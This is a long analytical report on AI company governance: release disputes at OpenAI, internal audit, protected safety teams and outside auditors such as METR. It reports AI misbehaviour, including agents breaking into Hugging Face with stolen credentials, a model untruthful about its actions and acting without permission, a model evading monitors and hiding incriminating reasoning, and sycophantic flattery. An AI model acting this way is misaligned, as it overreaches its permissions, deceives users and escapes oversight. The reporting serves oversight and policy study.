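Three technology companies broke up AI ethics or safety teams in 2023 and 2024. In March 2023 Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team, which had helped product designers apply the company's AI principles, but kept its Office of Responsible AI. In November 2023 Meta split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to its generative AI group. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which had worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, after both team leaders resigned.

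A team's work can continue after the team is disbanded. Staff who join a product group can influence decisions that they used to hear about only afterwards, and Meta's move could in principle have had that effect. But they may no longer have a budget or a leader who can object on their behalf. Repeated reorganisations also break the informal relationships that many ethics staff told Ali and colleagues they relied on.

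### Whether anyone takes the advice

An organisation chart shows who can give advice and who can reject it, but not how often the advice changed a decision. OpenAI's leadership could accept every recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group because it respects the group's judgement, or because the group recommends only what it expects the leadership to accept. Neither the chart nor a count of rejected recommendations would distinguish between the two cases.

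A better test would compare what evaluators wrote before they heard from management with what the company eventually did. Anthropic should have some of the evidence, because its board and the Trust receive the internal comments on each Risk Report. An outside reviewer could check how many serious objections led to more tests, stronger safeguards or a delay. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but the reviewer checks whether the company followed the policy's procedures, not whether its decisions were sound.

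Companies sometimes disclose their own lapses. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It considered the effect on safety minimal, but the second lapse could have mattered, because weak testing makes a model look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, though both lapses were failures to follow a testing procedure. A company would find it much more awkward to disclose that its chief executive had launched a model against its evaluators' advice.

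A public decision to pause releases doesn't show much about who influenced it. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, announced the pause in an essay. Anthropic's policy lets the chief executive pause at any time, so this example is weak evidence about the harder case, in which evaluators want to stop a release and the chief executive doesn't.

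## Reported disputes over AI releases

Disagreements between evaluators and executives usually become public only when someone leaves the company, talks to a reporter or has to explain a failure. Seven cases between 2022 and 2026 are well enough known to compare, and all concern OpenAI's models. In four, a model reached users after a missed or hurried review, or despite testers' doubts. In the other three, OpenAI held a model back.

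### A test in India without the safety board

In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose job was to review powerful new models before the public used them. Late that year, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the board's approval.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the *New York Times* in June 2024, based on what colleagues had told him. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. It later confirmed that a small test had mixed in answers from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board hadn't reviewed the test beforehand.

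Microsoft was preparing the AI version of Bing that it launched in February 2023, so its product staff had an obvious reason to want reactions from real users. It isn't publicly known who authorised the test. The board could not object because it hadn't heard about the test, and giving its members more time or job security would not have changed that. An information barrier between product and safety staff would have made it more likely that the board was not told. A technical lock that stopped the model from answering outside users until the board had recorded its approval might have worked.

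### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. In July, the *Washington Post* reported that safety staff had felt pressure to rush through a new testing procedure to meet the launch date, and that the company had completed the tests in a single week. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. An unnamed employee told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process."

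OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. An unnamed member of the Preparedness team said that the week had been enough to finish the tests but that the company was rethinking its approach. Jan Leike's resignation over "shiny products", which Goldman and Kahn covered, came the same week as the launch.

The complaint is about the schedule. Nobody has shown that the tests missed a danger that another month would have revealed, but a team still learning a new procedure needs time to repeat a test that went wrong. An information barrier couldn't have given the testers that time. They needed either a later launch or the power to postpone it. Hiding the launch date from them would have been pointless, because they had to know it to finish on time.

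### From months of testing to days

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests on its newest models from months to days. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. Staff and outside groups had tested GPT-4 for six months before its release in 2023, but some testers had less than a week for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to launch. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said testers had found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months.

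OpenAI answered that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Both claims could be true, but only if automation saves a great deal of time. Suppose testers take 60 days on average to find a particular dangerous capability, and have the same chance of finding it each day until they do. They have about a 95% chance of finding it in six months and about an 11% chance in one week. If automation makes them four times as fast, their chance in one week rises to 37%. They would have to work about 26 times as fast to have the same chance in one week as they had in six months.

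Former staff also objected that OpenAI often tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released. OpenAI said the versions were basically identical. An evaluator can check such a claim only with access to the training records, which a barrier between evaluators and engineers might block. More time for evaluators, or a rule letting them decide when they had finished, would have dealt with the main complaint.

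### How approval ratings outweighed the testers

Two weeks after that report, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that flattered users. By the company's own account, it knew some testers were uneasy but gave more weight to users' approval, so haste wasn't the main problem. OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers".

The testers knew less than it may seem in hindsight. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but nobody flagged it during the hands-on testing, where some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Other employees were researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but OpenAI had not yet made their work part of its launch checks. The company had not connected the testers' vague worry about this model with the research on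 the kind of harm it might cause, a failure similar to the handling of booster data before the Challenger accident. A barrier between research and product staff would have made that connection even harder to make.

No launch rule covered the problem either. The tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for deception and false statements mainly to track progress.

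OpenAI doesn't say who made the decision or mention any lobbying by commercial staff, but users' approval had much the same effect as lobbying would have. The A/B test compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use, and anyone responsible for a product's growth wants those figures to rise. Commercial pressure can influence a safety decision through the choice of measure, and a ban on contact between product managers and evaluators would not have prevented that.

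Averages like these are also bad at revealing rare harm. Suppose 100,000 people each rate one answer, half rating the old version and half the new, and about 70% approve. The measured difference between the versions will typically be off by about 0.3 percentage points by chance. If one answer in 1,000 goes to someone in a crisis, and the new version turns all of those ratings from approval to disapproval, the average falls by only 0.1 points, which the test would probably miss.

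Some of those people might have given the flattering answer a thumbs-up, since someone who is furious with a relative may well like a chatbot that agrees the relative is to blame. In that case, a longer A/B test with more users would have given OpenAI a more precise measurement of how much users liked the answers, not of whether the answers were good for them.

The fault also became clear in use. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April and spent the next two days watching early use and other signals, including user feedback. By Sunday it could see the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first and shorter explanation,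 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

User data misled OpenAI before the launch and helped it find the mistake afterwards. A complete ban on giving product data to safety staff would have kept both the misleading and the helpful data from them. A barrier could have helped if it had instead required executives to respond in writing to the testers' concern before seeing any ratings. They would then have had to ask what was wrong with the model rather than whether a vague worry outweighed thousands of satisfied users. They might still have dismissed the worry, since nobody could explain it.

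Structural independence seems more likely to have helped, if it had included the authority to hold the update until somebody had investigated. Extra time would also have helped, but only if the company had used it to find out what bothered the testers. OpenAI later promised to approve each model's behaviour explicitly before launch and to give hands-on testing more weight. For some releases, it also planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model and comment on it directly, which can reveal problems that a thumbs-up rating hides.

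The software developer and blogger Simon Willison had criticised OpenAI's first explanation as thin. In *2nd May 2025*, Willison (2025) compared the company's fuller account to a good engineering report on a service failure. That account is unusually frank about the decision, but it is still the company's version, and it omits how many testers were uneasy and how strongly they expressed their concerns.

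### A model that OpenAI couldn't take back

A few months later, Altman himself postponed the release of a language model whose weights OpenAI planned to publish so that anyone could download and run it. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* reports that the company had already delayed the launch once, from earlier in the summer of 2025. A week before the new date, Altman announced that OpenAI needed more time for safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", and didn't know how long they would take. OpenAI released the model that August.

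Altman said that weights "can't be pulled back" once they are out. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o in a day, but it could never retrieve a model that people had downloaded. This makes delaying the release of weights more valuable and probably easier to defend to product staff.

It isn't clear that there was a dispute. Altman didn't say whether evaluators had found something worrying or just hadn't finished, or whether anyone at OpenAI wanted to launch on time. As chief executive, he granted the extra time without any publicly known information barrier or outside veto.

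### The training pause of August 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI slowed both the training and the release of its models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons: OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face during a test, and Astra, which had no part in that attack, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability. According to Fortune (2026), the company told journalists that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack, though the attack had shown how urgent they were.

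Immediately after the attack, OpenAI suspended research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools connected to the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good answers, on the latest models it intended to release for two weeks. OpenAI said its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

Commercial staff presumably wanted to release Astra sooner, but none has publicly described the decision. OpenAI acknowledged that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Altman argued in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that safety, not business pressure, should set the company's pace. In its posts, OpenAI does not name the person who ordered the pause, though its framework leaves such decisions to the leadership.

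It is hard to tell how much the pause delayed Astra's release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the planned release date was unclear. The model came out 27 days after OpenAI announced the slowdown, but part of that time might have passed before the launch even without the pause.

OpenAI also gave some staff the power to stop work in progress. It now uses automated monitors on training runs and tests in which its more capable models use tools. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI alerts its safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

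This resembles the safety-case rule, because missing evidence counts against continuing. It is also nearly the opposite of an information barrier, since researchers and safety staff receive the same alert and investigate together. The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, an estimated 20% of the amount used for the activity it covers.

Managers still control the rules that caused the delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. The company said it wanted to extend its safeguards, and the rewrite could well make the framework stricter. But a threshold protects evaluators less if the executives it restrains can change it.

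Safety concerns did not prevail on every point. When OpenAI released Astra, it disclosed that the model was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its written reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers instructed it to try. Other results favoured release. In a test that tempted models to attack surrounding security systems instead of completing their task, Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so 56% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI judged that the improvements and extra safeguards were enough to justify release.

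### A cancelled launch in September 2026

Less than a month after releasing Astra, OpenAI canceled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It wasn't always truthful with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

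OpenAI had a good deal to lose by delaying the model. It had planned an October launch in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, and the new model was better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. News of the delay came the day before the company's annual conference for software developers, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press report (Beaumont, 2026). Neither report identifies who made the final decision.

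Customers want an assistant that keeps working until it finishes a job, but a model trained to persist may also persist when it ought to stop and ask. Beaumont relayed Jain's view that OpenAI had to balance the model's persistence against unauthorised behaviour. To judge where an assistant oversteps, evaluators need to know what customers expect it to do unprompted, so a barrier that withheld product information would make that judgement harder.

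In its April 2025 decision, OpenAI used its deception tests mainly to track progress, and afterwards it promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. Seventeen months later, a poor result on deception helped stop one. This is the best public evidence that the promise changed what the company did. The change required new release rules but no separation of staff, and OpenAI had put its safety teams under a research executive only two months before that launch was stopped.

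However, unlike the GPT-4o testers, the researchers in September 2026 could point to measured results that were worse than the previous model's. The case doesn't show whether OpenAI would now stop a launch because experienced testers felt uneasy.

OpenAI was also under much more outside pressure. The week before, it had disclosed that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation, and it had again paused training of its most advanced models. Altman and other industry leaders were calling for a slowdown, and AI executives were due at the White House the next day. Another incident after a launch would have been very embarrassing. With less pressure, the same test results might have led OpenAI to a different decision.

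### What Robinson and Benton said when they left

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI a few days later and explained why in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. Robinson had worked there for three and a half years, overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. Robinson concluded that the company's "culture is broken".

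Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a model, looks for problems and improves its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's argument that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as AI systems become more capable. The GPT-4o update fits this description. OpenAI discovered the model's flattery by releasing the update to the public, and wrote afterwards that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems. Discovering a fault this way was perhaps tolerable when the company could reverse it within a day, but it would be terrible if the fault were a model's ability to shut down hospitals.

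Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that Robinson proposed running AI companies more like nuclear power plants, with slow planning and several layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. Robinson described former colleagues as smart and hard-working but thought that the company "sprints from one launch to the next". This is an argument for more time and redundant checks rather than for an information barrier.

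OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring of models in use. It also said it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. The cancelled launch gives that reply some support, but Robinson's criticism was broader, and a company can stop one bad model while still moving too fast in general.

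Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every leading developer to spend too little on safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Benton writes that many safety researchers feel trapped because if their company stops, less careful people may take its place, and if it continues, the researchers may contribute to enormous harm.

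Benton doesn't describe a particular release or accuse Anthropic's sales staff of influencing an evaluation. If Benton's diagnosis is right, separating evaluators from sales staff would achieve little, because the pressure also affects the executives who receive the evaluators' findings. Even a safety team with a veto might hesitate to use it if its members believed a more reckless rival would take the lead. Benton instead wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, report dangerous incidents and near misses, and accept independent assessments.

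Anthropic's public position on slowing down shifted around this time. Axios reported that in mid-August the company maintained it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. By early October its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the whole industry to slow down, and Constantin reported that Altman backed the plan. In his proposal, Amodei accepts part of Benton's argument, that one company can't easily escape the race alone, but he doesn't address Benton's demand that outsiders be able to check what happens inside.

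### Which disputes become public

Current or former staff disclosed the hurried and missing reviews, while OpenAI announced or explained the three delays. Both kinds of source are selective. Someone who resigns in protest has usually lost an argument, so resignations reveal few of the occasions when evaluators won. A company has more reason to publicise a delay that makes it look responsible than to mention a launch that its evaluators opposed and that turned out fine.

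Many of the successes that supporters of close contact between commercial and safety teams hope for would go unreported. An evaluator might find a fault and an engineer might fix it within days, so the launch would go ahead on time and nobody would have a reason to call a reporter. Public disputes therefore probably understate the benefits of close contact. They may also understate its harms, because an evaluator who softens a finding to stay on good terms with product staff is unlikely to disclose it.

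Hindsight makes it hard to judge how much weight the testers' unease about the April 2025 update deserved. The update was one of five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and OpenAI hasn't revealed whether testers felt uneasy about the others. If they objected only to this one, their unease was a very good guide to which update to block and a strong reason to give them more authority, but it was a poor guide if they objected to all five.

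Another problem is that the reported disputes are concentrated at OpenAI, which has had several well-known departures and whose products attract a lot of press attention. Fewer disputes are known at Google or Anthropic, which could mean that their evaluators get their way more often or that their staff talk to outsiders less. Even at OpenAI, the public knows of disputes over only a handful of launches, while Robinson alone oversaw the safety reports for 12.

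## Internal audit, outside evaluators and legal requirements

Resignations and leaks are an unreliable way to learn whether a company listens to its evaluators. Several researchers propose that an internal auditor who reports to the board, or an outside evaluator, should check this. Another proposal would make safety staff harder to dismiss. California, the European Union and the White House have since introduced requirements or commitments that overlap with these proposals.

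### Designs between full separation and full integration

A company could combine most of the designs in this table.

| Design | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full separation | All contact and shared information between evaluators and product staff | Pressure from executives who manage both groups | Evaluators lose evidence about the model and its use |
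| Narrow barrier, such as secret test prompts or approval ratings withheld until evaluators record a verdict | One kind of information at one stage | Deadlines, pay and lobbying | It covers only the influences that someone foresaw |
| Supervised contact | Private lobbying | Technical questions, with a chaperone or a log | It slows repairs, and staff can talk elsewhere |
| Protected safety team | The use of jobs, budgets and pay as pressure | Product information and everyday contact | Management may come to treat the team as an opponent |
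| Internal audit | Nothing directly | All contact between the teams | Managers can win the auditors over |
| Outside evaluators | The company's monopoly on judging its own models | All contact between the teams | The company controls access and can limit what they publish |
| Full integration | Nothing | Everything | Evaluators depend on the people whose work they judge |

Full separation, narrow barriers and supervised contact are information barriers. A protected team has structural independence. Auditors and outside evaluators check the teams without changing how they are set up.

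### Three lines in an AI company

Many large companies organise risk management using the three lines model. The first line does the work and manages its risks, the second supports and challenges the first, and the third consists of internal auditors who report to the board. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) sets out who would fill each role at an AI company.

Research leads and product managers would form the first line, under an executive such as the chief technology officer. The second line, mainly a risk management team and the legal and compliance staff, would write policies, supply specialist knowledge and question how well the first line handles its risks. Internal audit would examine the work of both lines.

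Suppose a company is building an office assistant that can send email. The product manager has to find out whether it might send one client's records to another client. A risk specialist asks whether the tests included the email connection, and objects if they didn't. An auditor later checks whether the specialist had the time and standing to object, and what happened after any objection.

The first two lines both belong to management, so evaluators moved from one to the other would still answer to the chief executive. It is also unclear which line evaluators belong in. Schuett notes that technical safety teams could do second-line work but rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk, and he suggests companies generally avoid giving them that role. In his scheme, identifying a model's risks is a first-line duty, which would put many evaluators in the same line as the engineers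 who train the model.

The model also depends on information moving between the lines. Schuett relays the criticism that second-line staff may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them. NASA's reviewers had that problem, and an information barrier would make it worse.

Arndorfer and Minto, two other critics whom Schuett cites, found that first-line staff at banks had incentives to put profit ahead of risk. Second-line staff often worked so closely with them that they picked up the same attitudes, and many lacked the expertise to challenge what they saw. With several sets of checkers, each may also assume that another will catch a problem.

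In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. He treats its popularity as weak evidence in its favour and the scandals at companies that used it as weak evidence against it. He thinks its effect depends mostly on how a company puts it into practice.

### The case for internal auditors

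Schuett (2023) argues more fully for the third line in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. He uses "internal audit" to mean a team that is independent of senior management and reports to the board. In an expert survey he conducted with colleagues, 86% of respondents supported having such a team.

Most directors work part-time and learn about the company from the executives they are supposed to supervise, who may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer can tell the board how dangerous a model is, and the head of internal audit can tell it how far to trust that assessment.

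Developers often evaluate their own models during training, and because they want to release the models, they may unintentionally play down a worrying result. Schuett suggests that auditors attend the meetings where staff discuss results and challenge interpretations that look biased. Auditors could also check whether the company is following its own safety framework, because a pause would cost a developer a great deal and employees therefore have a strong incentive to decide that the safeguards are good enough.

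Auditors could also receive reports from whistleblowers. In Schuett's example, an engineer sees early signs of power-seeking in a model, and the research lead threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. An auditor could take the matter to the board without sensitive details leaving the company.

Such a team would probably not have spotted the sycophancy in GPT-4o before its release. But it could have told directors that OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and no rule for acting on testers' unease, and the directors could have fixed both gaps in advance.

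Schuett acknowledges that auditors take up the time of senior researchers and executives, who may resent the scrutiny, and that they can delay a launch. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods. If they had taken a serious flaw to the board, OpenAI might have had to repeat part of the assessment, adding weeks or months. He argues that such delays can also benefit the company. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

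Capture by management is a more serious objection. Auditors may formally report to the board, but senior managers often find informal ways to influence them, and Schuett describes staying independent as a constant challenge for every audit team. He recommends outside checks to complement internal audit. Few people understand both auditing and AI, and an auditor who can't follow the technical work has to accept managers' explanation of it.

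He also observes a divide between product and safety teams at some developers, which makes it harder for auditors to get quick and honest answers. A strict barrier between those teams could deepen the divide.

There is somewhat more evidence for internal audit than for the three lines model as a whole. Schuett cites a survey of 37 chief audit executives in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units without an audit. But an audit might reassure managers even if it changed very little.

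### How an audit might work

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) turns the proposal into a set of practical choices. The company first has to decide whether its auditors will examine the models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring) or the company's decision-making.

Testing models gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it costs the most, delays releases, and produces results that go out of date quickly as people invent new attacks. Decision-making procedures change slowly, and auditors can examine them without access to the model. Gomez and colleagues include release rules, escalation and powers to override a decision among these procedures.

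An audit of decisions is also the kind of audit best suited to detecting commercial influence. Auditors could compare an evaluator's first draft with the version that reached the chief executive, and ask who requested each change. They could also count how often a team got the extra week it asked for, and they could do all of this without judging whether a model is dangerous.

Deciding how often to audit is difficult. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model release happens roughly every 110 days, so a company audited once a year would release about three models between audits. They consider quarterly audits, reviews triggered by particular events and continuous auditing, all of which make more work for the teams under review.

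A company can employ its auditors, hire an outside firm or do both. Employees pose less of a security risk than outside auditors but may be less independent. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed arrangement, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in specialists and controls how much each one sees.

Auditors who read only organisation charts and policies will learn little about what people really do. They can learn more from interviews and incident records, and still more from test results, logs and code, but each increase in access also increases the damage a leak could cause. The paper's options for limiting that damage include giving different auditors different levels of access, having them examine material in a controlled "clean room", and limiting how long or how quickly they can view it. These measures are information barriers around the auditors, meant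 to protect secrets.

### Protecting safety staff like central bankers

An auditor can report that managers pressured an evaluator, but the evaluator may have lost their job by then. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, proposed protecting safety teams roughly as US law protects the Federal Reserve.

A president facing an election might want low interest rates, even if they caused inflation later. The law therefore limits the president's power over the Federal Reserve. Its leaders serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only for cause. The bank funds itself with interest on the government securities it owns, so Congress doesn't set its budget.

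Caputo applied this to OpenAI's Preparedness team and Safety Advisory Group as they were in 2024. The chief executive controlled who joined the groups that reviewed models, and the board relied on those groups for the information it needed to check the chief executive. The advisory group could also decide that a risk the Preparedness team had identified wasn't a real problem and recommend doing nothing.

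He proposed three changes. The board would have to ratify appointments, whereas the framework required only consultation. Members would be protected from removal. A separate fund that didn't depend on the company's growth would pay for their work. Members would stay in contact with the rest of the company, so evaluators could still learn from engineers and product staff.

The separate fund is the most unusual part for a young company. NASA eventually funded its technical authority separately from the programmes that the authority checked, but the money still came from NASA. An AI developer short of cash could try to reclaim the fund unless a trust or other outside body held it. Even with a separate fund, the value of evaluators' shares would still depend on the company's prospects.

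Caputo concedes that independent teams would create friction and use resources that could go into beneficial products. He also acknowledges that US courts have become less willing to accept independent agencies, on much the same grounds. But he argues that the case for independence is stronger inside an AI developer, because a president at least serves the public, whereas a company's pursuit of profit can conflict with the public good.

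A board can also lose a dispute with the chief executive. OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman in November 2023, but within days he was back and most of them were leaving. Caputo takes this as a reason to protect both directors and staff, since a board needs informed staff and must be able to defend them. He still expects government regulation to be necessary.

### Rules for outside auditors

An outside evaluator doesn't need protection from dismissal by the developer's chief executive, but may need the developer's money and always needs its cooperation. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out rules to limit that dependence:

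- Auditors disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit.
- Standard terms of engagement stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor.
- People who move between an AI company and an auditor, in either direction, wait through a cooling-off period.
- Auditors choose their own measures and criteria, so they don't merely confirm the company's.
- The company can correct factual errors but can't exert undue influence on the conclusions.

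The rule on shopping around addresses the weakness seen in credit ratings, where issuers choose and pay the agency. The rule on factual errors resembles the way banks let a company check parts of an analyst's report without seeing the rating. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, which suggests that disclosure alone wouldn't satisfy them.

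The auditors combine this independence with extensive access. Depending on the audit, they might see a model's internal workings, its training process, records of how the company made decisions, and how it divides computing power between projects. They would also interview staff. A few members of the team might read the most sensitive material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The board and executives would receive the full report, as would regulators in some cases, and the public might get a summary or a redacted version.

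The paper defines four levels of assurance. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lowest level, which the paper describes as the best of current practice, and could rule out significant deception at the highest. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach the second level soon but say the top two aren't yet feasible.

Several of the paper's authors work for AI evaluation organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more outside evaluation. But the rules they propose would constrain those organisations as well as the AI companies.

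### What METR saw at Anthropic and what it could publish

METR has avoided the problem of payment from AI companies by relying on donations. It reports that it has taken no funding from these companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use significant free access to the companies' models.

In August 2026 METR began one of the deepest outside examinations of an AI developer so far. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) considers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for just over eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes a passage from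 METR saying that they saw internal data on training methods, computing power, unreleased models' test scores and forecasts for a future model.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. It let METR publish its main conclusions about risk, but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard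 to describe without revealing what they hid.

The redactions therefore left METR's conclusions intact but made them harder for others to check. Readers could examine the benchmark analysis, which gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, or between 1.1 and 2.9 times depending on the method. They had to trust METR on much of the rest. Mowshowitz notes that the missing material included the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears on whether progress will keep accelerating. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all.

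METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, but not yet a doubling. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private wording was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2x, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly be above 2x. Using numbers from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97x.

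METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had trouble telling how close a judgment this was.

Redactions had mattered less before. In October 2025, METR (2025) judged that the redactions in an earlier Anthropic report were justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The subject matter probably explains much of the difference. Evidence that AI is speeding up a company's research is also evidence of how to speed up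 research, so competitors would want to read it for the same reason regulators would.

METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic despite needing its cooperation. In May, METR (2026) argued that the equivalent section of the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. Anthropic still gave METR extensive access three months later, which is encouraging, but the company could have refused.

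Outside evaluators need their own information barriers to keep a developer's trust. METR (2026) sorts confidential information into six levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name, much as banks do with a secret takeover.

### The Hugging Face investigation and three dismissals

Developers also control what their own safety staff may tell outside evaluators. At OpenAI, this became a public dispute in the autumn of 2026.

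In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers in search of information they needed for a task, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and let METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examine its internal records of the attack.

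Their report came out in late August. They called their investigation "brief", but NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) credits the report with clarifying the scale of the attack and how far the agents had misbehaved. On 12 September Altman announced that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. Korbak and colleagues describe this as a public commitment to ongoing, "employee-like access".

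Less than three weeks later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on it and was coordinating with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models open to monitoring. Jasmine Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases.

OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but didn't link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. It told NPR that each of them had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that the outside work was part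 of the complaint. OpenAI gave no details of what anyone had shared, and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

The former employees gave different accounts. Korbak said OpenAI had told him in person, without giving details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the company had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked trade secrets, which he denied doing.

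Wang said that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, a matter unrelated to outside evaluators. The three researchers said that the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. They said she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

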